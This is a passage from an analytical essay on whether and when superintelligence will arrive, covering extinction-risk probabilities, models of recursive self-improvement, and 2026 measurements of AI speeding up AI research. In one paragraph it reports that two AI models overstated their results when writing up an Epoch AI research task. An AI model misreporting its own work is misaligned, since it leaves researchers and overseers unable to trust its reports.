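Nielsen's own view has also changed. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he wrote that people were likely to build superintelligence within three decades, and perhaps much sooner, unless a disaster or a major effort to slow down prevented it. If "likely" means more than 50 per cent, and superintelligence requires two conditions, A and B, then P(A) and P(B|A) must each be more than 50 per cent, because their product can't be larger than either one.

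People still disagree about how far progress will go. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI will eventually stop improving, but sees no compelling argument that it will stop at any particular point, such as just below the human level. The lack of such an argument counts against a very low P(A), and also makes it hard to be confident about how far beyond humans machines will go.

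The psychologist Steven Pinker, to whom Alexander was replying, had argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. His argument is more relevant to P(B|A). A machine that designed a better chip would still have to wait for a factory to make it. Such delays could make a rapid process slow, but would not necessarily stop it.

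The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it "completely baseless" to say that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the operations a machine would carry out to build a smarter one. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that the same argument would have counted against advances that have since happened. For example, in 2015 nobody could have specified the operations by which a computer would write a fluent essay, and within a few years computers were writing them. Hattiangadi's observation makes it hard to defend a precise date, but it is not a reason to give that date a low probability.

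P(C|B) has changed least, and Nielsen now objects to estimating probabilities of this kind. He calls the "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because the outcome depends on choices that people have yet to make. He had heard employees of AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as if their own decisions made no difference. A smoker who says "there's a 60 per cent chance I'll still be smoking next year" makes a similar mistake if he treats the number as a fact he can only observe, though his doctor can reasonably make the same forecast. So Nielsen's objection applies most strongly to people deciding whether and how to build superintelligence, and much less to outsiders predicting what those people will do.

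### Uncertainty without known odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk when it runs a roulette wheel. A company that launches a new kind of product faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, because it has no past results from which to calculate its chances.

A single probability can hide how much evidence it is based on. Suppose that one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would say that a ball from either urn has a 50 per cent chance of being red, but they know much more about the first urn. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. We cannot tell from the number alone whether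 he has strong evidence on both sides or very little on either.

Some philosophers therefore allow imprecise credences, which are ranges of probabilities. They would assign 50 per cent to red from the first urn and the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent to red from the second. We can think of a person with an imprecise credence as a committee whose members each assign a single probability. The person considers one event more likely than another only if every member agrees. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately. Imprecise credences can avoid the indifference problem, because the person in the earlier table no longer has to choose between 25, 50 and 75 per cent.

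Nielsen's range for P(A), from 0.1 to 0.9, covers the opinions that various reasonable people might hold, and each of them could have a single number in mind. One person could also adopt the whole range as an imprecise credence. If that person then saw evidence nine times as likely if A was true as if it was false, the bottom would rise to 0.5 and the top to about 0.99.

A person who begins with the full range from 0 to 1 can't learn in this way. Some member of the committee always starts so close to zero that the evidence barely changes their estimate. For example, evidence a thousand times as likely if A is true as if it is false would raise a probability of one in a billion only to about one in a million. However strong the evidence, the range would still stretch almost from 0 to 1. To learn anything, we have to exclude the most extreme opinions at the start, and that requires the same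 kind of argument as a precise estimate.

Cowen calls all specific scenarios "pretty unlikely". That is a claim about the odds, so his position is not pure Knightian uncertainty, which would mean having no idea of the odds.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance of doom "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The mathematician Gowers says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. He has nevertheless joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, partly because he does not know how worried to be and the stakes are so high. He notes that reducing the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more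 than eight million lives on average. Gowers and Cowen are both very uncertain but draw nearly opposite practical conclusions, so their uncertainty can't explain why they differ.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10 per cent. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public hears such a figure as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

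The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of the three ways to justify a probability provides adequate ones here.

Forecasters can extrapolate from past cases, as car insurers do, but human extinction caused by AI resembles nothing that has happened. They can use a theory, as astronomers do when they work out the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. Or they can rely on judgement, but their judgements differ enormously.

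In a months-long tournament in 2022, AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

We can normally decide which forecasters to trust by checking their past forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for very unlikely events. They imagine a perfect forecaster, and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, the second forecaster overestimates it by a factor of ten thousand. The two would still give identical forecasts for most events, and their scores would differ very little. A judge would need about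 a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform or destroy the world are more likely to study it. Under the first of those scoring rules, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens also receives an infinite penalty, so a person with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report the upper end. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is good evidence that the worry is not just company marketing, but Narayanan and Kapoor would say that it tells us little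 about the size of the risk, because averaging many guesses does not remove a bias that the guessers share.

Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) attributed their argument to a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This criticism is mistaken, because they say they largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, where Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-time events, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. They object only to basing policy on probabilities with so little support.

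Aryeh Englander made a better reply in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay. He pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position too. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander accepts this but wants the policies to work well if the risk is high, too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle about how governments should treat citizens, but it can't be used to estimate the risk.

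A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. This works for progress, which people can check as it happens, but if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast. A project involving Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasting accuracy, tries to reduce this problem. According to Harford, it has AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe small disasters, and may be able to use their frequency to estimate the risk of larger ones, as with asteroids. The systems forecast a less than 5 per cent chance that AI will kill about a billion people by 2050. Killing everyone would include killing a billion, so this forecast and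 Hubinger's cannot both be right.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objections are weaker against forecasts of arrival. Few informed people now consider superintelligence a one-in-a-million possibility, so the problem of scoring forecasts of very rare events matters less. People can also check any forecast that has a date. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones if the milestones are defined well enough. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure. But the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not think that passing exams showed whether AI could even replace workers.

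## The view that the singularity is a hypothesis that evidence can test

People can check a dated forecast only when its date arrives, which may be after their deaths. A theory about how an event will happen can often be tested much sooner, because it implies that certain other things will happen first. In a list of questions for a conference in Munich, Eden (2010) asked what the "empirical content" of the singularity hypothesis is, and how anyone could refute or corroborate it. He also asked what, if anything, is accelerating, and which measurements show this.

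These questions are easiest to answer for Good's intelligence explosion. If it is coming by the route he described, AI should do a growing share of AI research, which should make AI improve faster and speed up the research again. People can look for each part of this feedback loop now.

Evidence against a loop of runaway self-improvement would not settle whether machines will surpass humans. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argued that runaway growth is improbable, but he still expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years.

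### Vinge's signs of non-arrival

In his 1993 article, Vinge tried to imagine what signs people would see if the singularity was not going to happen. He cited a debate at a 1992 workshop, where most participants expected computer hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers then might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

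Vinge reasoned that if this minority was right, or if Penrose or Searle was right about machines and minds, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. People would have very powerful hardware with impressive uses, but nothing would ever "wake up".

Something like this levelling off happened in the mid-2000s, when processor clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles a second after rising for decades. But the main cause was heat, and manufacturers kept raising performance by putting more processors on each chip. According to Thorstad, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Someone who watched only clock speeds might have concluded that Vinge's sign had appeared.

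A levelling off of hardware performance would be weak evidence against a singularity, because chips run into physical limits whether or not machines can think. The cause Vinge proposed, that machines remain unable to do design work, would be stronger evidence, because Good's loop could not start without that ability, however fast the hardware became.

Vinge also described signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and even the most radical ideas would quickly become commonplace. People can measure how much work is automated, but it would be hard to say how commonplace an idea has to become before it counts as evidence.

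### A model of the loop

A simple equation shows how the strength of the loop affects the speed of progress:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*ᵖ

Here *I* is the level of machine intelligence on some chosen scale, and d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises. The number *k* sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the *k* used earlier for Good's chain of improvements. The exponent *p* determines how strongly existing intelligence speeds up further gains. If *p* is 0, intelligence rises at the same rate however intelligent the machines are. If *p* is 1, machines twice as intelligent improve twice as fast.

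When *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last. When *p* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When *p* is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and *I* becomes infinite on a definite date.

Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year. After *t* years, *I* is (1 + 0.01*t*)¹⁰ if *p* is 0.9, and 1/(1 − 0.01*t*)¹⁰ if *p* is 1.1. If *p* is 1, *I* is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power 0.1*t*.

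| Years | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 50 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

After ten years, the highest curve is only about 11 per cent above the lowest, and nobody can measure intelligence that precisely. Yet one of them leads to an explosion and another to growth that gradually slows.

Nobody knows *k* in advance either, so a researcher has to estimate it from the same data, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If *k* is about 0.105 for the slowest curve and 0.095 for the fastest, all three pass through 2.72 in year 10. In year 5 their values are 1.67, 1.65 and 1.63. A researcher with ten years of measurements accurate to within 2 per cent could not distinguish them, but after about 105 years the fastest curve becomes infinite while the slowest has reached only about 1,700.

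A decade of smooth exponential growth is therefore compatible with both futures, though it does rule out extreme values of *p*. With *p* at 2 and *k* at 0.1, for example, the model would have reached infinity in year 10.

No real system can reach infinity. A computer contains a finite amount of matter, runs on a finite supply of energy and cannot send signals faster than light. If *p* is above 1 for a while, it must fall before the date of the blow-up. The infinite value therefore shows only that the equation no longer describes the system.

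Population growth provides a real example. Thorstad describes a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In the equation above, their *p* was about 2. That day passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s as families had fewer children.

The model was badly wrong, but the population still nearly tripled after its publication. Machine intelligence could also increase greatly even if its growth slows, since the slowest curve in the table still rises a thousandfold within a century. So showing that *p* is below 1 would count heavily against an explosion but much less against the eventual arrival of superintelligence.

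### Whether better machines design proportionately better machines

Chalmers's argument for AI++ depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that design ability always rises in proportion to intelligence. If people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that it can build a machine at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 73rd machine would be more than a thousand times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

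If every generation takes the same time, this is exponential growth, with *p* equal to 1. If more intelligent designers also work faster, *p* is above 1. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He considers the difference in their design abilities relatively small, although Turing's led to a computer and the average human's to "nothing of importance".

Thorstad finds this unconvincing. It is a single case from the beginning of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, and an explosion requires the thesis to hold through many generations. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These are good objections to Chalmers's evidence, though they leave open whether the thesis is true.

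Thorstad also gives direct reasons to expect growth to slow, the most important being that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the usual rate rose eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove this problem, because the remaining ideas would be hard for machines to find too.

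Thorstad uses the same figures against a model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom assumed that a more intelligent system applies more effort to improving itself and that it finds each improvement easier, which makes *p* equal to 2. In his example, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and is infinite after 18. Bostrom based the second assumption on Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had produced steady doublings, when in fact effort had risen eighteenfold.

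But the chip figures also support a reply to Thorstad. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, which is only about 14 per cent per doubling. If each doubling of machines' power increased the research they could do by more than 14 per cent, their research would grow faster than the effort needed for the next doubling.

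The equation can include both effects. Suppose doubling *I* multiplies the amount of research that machines can do by 2ᵃ and the amount needed for the next doubling by 2ᵇ. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to *I*ᵃ⁻ᵇ, so *p* = 1 + *a* − *b*, and growth is faster than exponential if *a* is greater than *b*. For chips, *b* was about 0.19. People did nearly all the research in those decades, so *a* was close to zero, and companies had to keep hiring more researchers. Thorstad himself notes that many arguments for an explosion already allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

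The disagreement therefore depends on whether *a* is greater than *b* in AI research, and on how long it stays greater. Chips may be a poor guide to *b*, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown much faster in some other fields. Thorstad argues separately that *a* is small, citing research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

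This argument depends on how one measures performance. Walsh points out that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings are such a scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player 800 points above should score about a hundred. A steady gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Whether *p* is above 1 can depend on which scale we use, and neither is the true measure of intelligence. How much a better machine speeds up research matters more for the feedback loop, and people can measure that in hours or months.

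Diminishing returns can also mean different things. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half as large as the one before, so a system could improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … This series grows so slowly that its total passes 10 only after 12,367 terms and 20 only after about 272 million. His example shows that diminishing returns need not impose a ceiling, but it doesn't support the idea of an intelligence explosion.

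Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks may be his hardest to answer. If machines can do nine-tenths of a job instantly and the last tenth takes as long as before, the job goes only ten times as fast. In general, if machines instantly do a share *s* of the work, the job goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Thorstad expects some parts of AI progress, such as mining materials and building factories and power stations, to be hard to speed up much.

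Research itself may contain bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considers a researcher who spends half the day writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to try. If every piece of code requires its share of that other work, even instant coding can only double the amount of code, because the other work will then fill the whole day. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A person who can write code almost instantly might, for example, need less of the other work for each piece of code, because they could try ten ideas instead of thinking carefully about which one to choose.

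Thorstad also thinks that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that people should give the singularity hypothesis a low credence until they have such evidence. This is reasonable for the hypothesis as he defines it, which requires sustained, accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But machines could surpass the best humans in nearly all intellectual work with much less growth than that, so a person can accept most of his case and still expect superintelligence.

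### Measurements of the loop in 2026

Walsh observed in 2016 that people had made every improvement to the algorithms of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, and in the autumn of 2026 several groups published measurements of the effect.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October studying the loop. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

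The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

A speed-up is evidence for the loop only if AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times.

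That guess is much less secure than the measurement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR called the guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

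The published figures still changed some minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could have argued that there had been one sudden jump rather than a general acceleration. Data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

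METR also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the idea that Thorstad's obstacles are already stopping the loop, but he was mainly concerned with growth over many generations of machines. His complaint about Chalmers's example of Turing applies here too, since one year of rapid progress covers only one part of the growth curve.

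Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. The growth model gives a reason to be cautious about that extrapolation. A typist who gets a word processor may work twice as fast from then on without doubling in speed again the next year. If AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, gave Anthropic a similar one-time gain, its progress would settle at about the new rate. If each improvement in AI is speeding up the next, the rate should rise again. So far, the public data fit both possibilities.

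Even when a threshold is written in advance, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

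OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

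This is good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work, but it does not directly show how much this speeds up AI progress. If agents instantly did 46 per cent of all research and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. But many tasks take longer than four hours, and failed attempts waste time. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can change because they choose differently. On the other hand, agents may help people with tasks the agents can't complete alone.

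The formula for bottlenecks implies that the last tasks to be automated matter most. Raising the automated share from 46 to 50 per cent would increase the speed from about 1.9 to 2 times the original, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent would increase it from 10 to 20 times. The agents' performance in their weakest areas may therefore be better evidence about a coming explosion than their average score.

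Google DeepMind got a different result from Anthropic. In October it reported that AI had not significantly sped up the laboratory's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

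About 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer them or contribute. If the other 12 per cent took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the work would go only about 1.14 times as fast. Steering a change usually takes less time than writing it, so the gain in coding was probably larger, but coding is only part of research. A company can therefore automate most of its code without its models visibly improving faster.

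Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to say something different a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect had become important only recently, or if he was using the term loosely to mean any help AI gives its developers. But his interview remark gives no rate of progress to compare with the October measurement, so it is weaker evidence.

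The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could produce new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked models to invent a training method that would match one people had recently devised, which the models had not seen. After running experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

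This suggests that invention remained a bottleneck for the models Epoch tested. But the test covered only one problem, which people had chosen because somebody had already found a good solution. AI might be poor at rediscovering a particular method and still find other useful ones.

Many other tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that success at such tasks may reveal little about research in general. In the two case studies it presents, from Kirgis and colleagues (2026), agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. METR's findings are similarly limited because they mostly concern well-specified tasks.

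The measurements support the first part of the loop more strongly than the rest. AI does a growing share of AI research, and it probably accelerated progress at one leading company. Nobody has yet shown that the resulting models accelerate progress again enough to keep the process going. To show this, researchers would need to separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff, money and computing power, which tend to grow at the same time.

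Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. They ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. The answer depends partly on whether those AIs would have to wait for computing power for their experiments. A company could investigate this on a small scale by giving some of its research teams half the usual computing power for a few months. If those teams progressed almost as fast as the others, a shortage of computing power would seem less likely to stop an explosion.

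## Whether future discoveries can be predicted

Researchers can measure how fast AI is improving today, but superintelligence may also depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. If nobody can foresee those ideas, then probably nobody can foresee what people will build with them. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper made a more general version of this argument, against predicting the course of history.

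### Popper's argument

Popper used "historicism" for the belief that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future, as Marx thought he had done for the collapse of capitalism. In *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, McDonough (2021) sets out Popper's case against this belief in five steps, roughly as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
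2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

The second step is the controversial one. Popper's reason for it was that if people could work out today what they will only discover tomorrow, they would already know it today. For example, a physicist in 1890 who had good grounds for predicting the contents of Einstein's theory of relativity would have discovered it in 1890.

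McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, such as how to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, which Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909.

New knowledge ruined Malthus's forecast, but it can't ruin every forecast. However much medicine improves, there can't be more 80-year-olds in 2100 than there are six-year-olds now. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can make some predictions, such as that certain economic developments will follow under certain conditions.

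Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes two objections. One is that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people don't have yet, then nobody has it yet. A professor could equally tell a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody knows the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

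This objection is correct but makes little practical difference. The article accepts that nobody anticipated an enormous amount of past knowledge, and that this will probably continue. So even if logic does not prove Popper's second step, experience supports it, though only to a degree. Some discoveries may be much easier to foresee than others.

The other objection, which matters more for superintelligence, is that people may be able to know some of the important developments in future history even if nobody can know all of them. Marxists could accept Popper's second step and still claim to know that capitalism will end. Similarly, someone could admit that most future science is unforeseeable and still have good reasons to expect superintelligence.

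### A machine that predicts itself

Popper knew that his brief statement of the second step was not a proof, and he referred readers to a longer argument. In a 1950 article on indeterminism in physics, he had imagined a calculating machine that obeys deterministic laws and is given the task of predicting its own future states.

The machine would need a complete description of its present state. But storing that description changes the state, so the machine must also describe the stored description, and so on. Popper compared this to Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes a year to write about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes.

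Timing is also a problem, because the machine's state at noon includes everything it has calculated by noon. To predict at eleven what it will have calculated by noon, it would have to finish those calculations by eleven. Popper concluded that such a machine could complete some predictions about itself only after the predicted events had happened. He extended this conclusion to groups of machines or scientists who share their results, and inferred that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

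A larger computer outside the machine might predict it, but nobody can stand outside human society. So Popper was probably right that a society cannot predict itself completely. But few people want a complete prediction. A laptop can correctly estimate that its battery will run out in about two hours, even though it can't calculate all its future states. The arrival of superintelligence is also a single, fairly coarse fact about the future, and Popper's machine might well be able to predict such facts about itself.

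### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre supported Popper with a story set in the Old Stone Age. A man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The man explains, with difficulty, what a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle would be, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to include the concept.

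The story works well for the wheel because inventing the wheel is mostly a matter of having the idea. Many other inventions are easy to describe but hard to make. Mises Wire mentions that some people predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a television set.

MacIntyre's speaker could also have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction is a specification, which states what the invention has to do but not how it will work. The British Parliament gave a specification in 1714 when it offered £20,000 to anyone who could find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. Many astronomers expected the solution to come from observations of the moon, but John Harrison met the standard with a very accurate watch, which his son tested on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62.

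But people can specify things that nobody will ever make. A forecaster therefore needs a reason to think that a discovery meeting the specification exists and that somebody will find it. Doctors have such a reason to expect resistance to a new antibiotic. They can't say which mutation will protect the bacteria, but enormous numbers of bacteria will mutate, and the drug will kill those without protection.

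Something similar may be true of science as Popper described it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought that scientists solve problems by making an imaginative leap to theories that go beyond existing knowledge, and then testing them. If so, nobody can deduce the next successful theory. But if a solution exists, someone is more likely to find it as more people or machines propose and test ideas.

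Good specified superintelligence in 1965 by saying what an "ultraintelligent machine" would do, although he did not know how to build one. MacIntyre's story therefore shows at most that nobody can describe in advance any radically new ideas the builders will need, not that the arrival of superintelligence is unpredictable. The builders may not need any such ideas if larger and better versions of current methods are enough.

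### Predicting progress without the ideas

Popper contrasted clocks, which are orderly and predictable, with clouds, which are not. McDonough explains that Popper thought modern science treats too many things as clocks, when the world is more like a cloud. But people can often predict how a cloud will behave as a whole, including whether it will bring rain, without predicting the path of any droplet.

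Scientific progress can be predictable in the same way if it consists of many small discoveries. Suppose a field makes an average of 400 independent discoveries a year. If the number varies only by chance, it will be within 10 per cent of that average in about 19 years out of 20. A forecaster could predict the rate of progress quite well without knowing what any of the discoveries would be. The number of transistors on a chip doubled regularly for decades, partly because of many small improvements of this kind.

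Progress that depends on one big idea is much less predictable. Suppose researchers take 20 years on average to find it, and their chance of finding it is the same in every year they are still looking. They then have a 22 per cent chance of finding it within five years and a 14 per cent chance of still looking after 40. A forecaster who knew all this could give sensible probabilities but not a useful date.

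AI companies have a convenient measure of progress for testing these ideas, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. To calculate the loss, testers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 25 per cent chance would have a loss of 1.39.

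Engineers can often forecast a model's loss before training it. For example, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But it trained GPT-4 in the same way as the smaller models, so the forecast did not depend on any new ideas.

Over several years, engineers also change their methods. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The approximate losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

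| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Between 2022 and early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Nobody in 2022 could have listed all the improvements engineers would make in that time, but a forecaster who assumed slow progress would have been about right.

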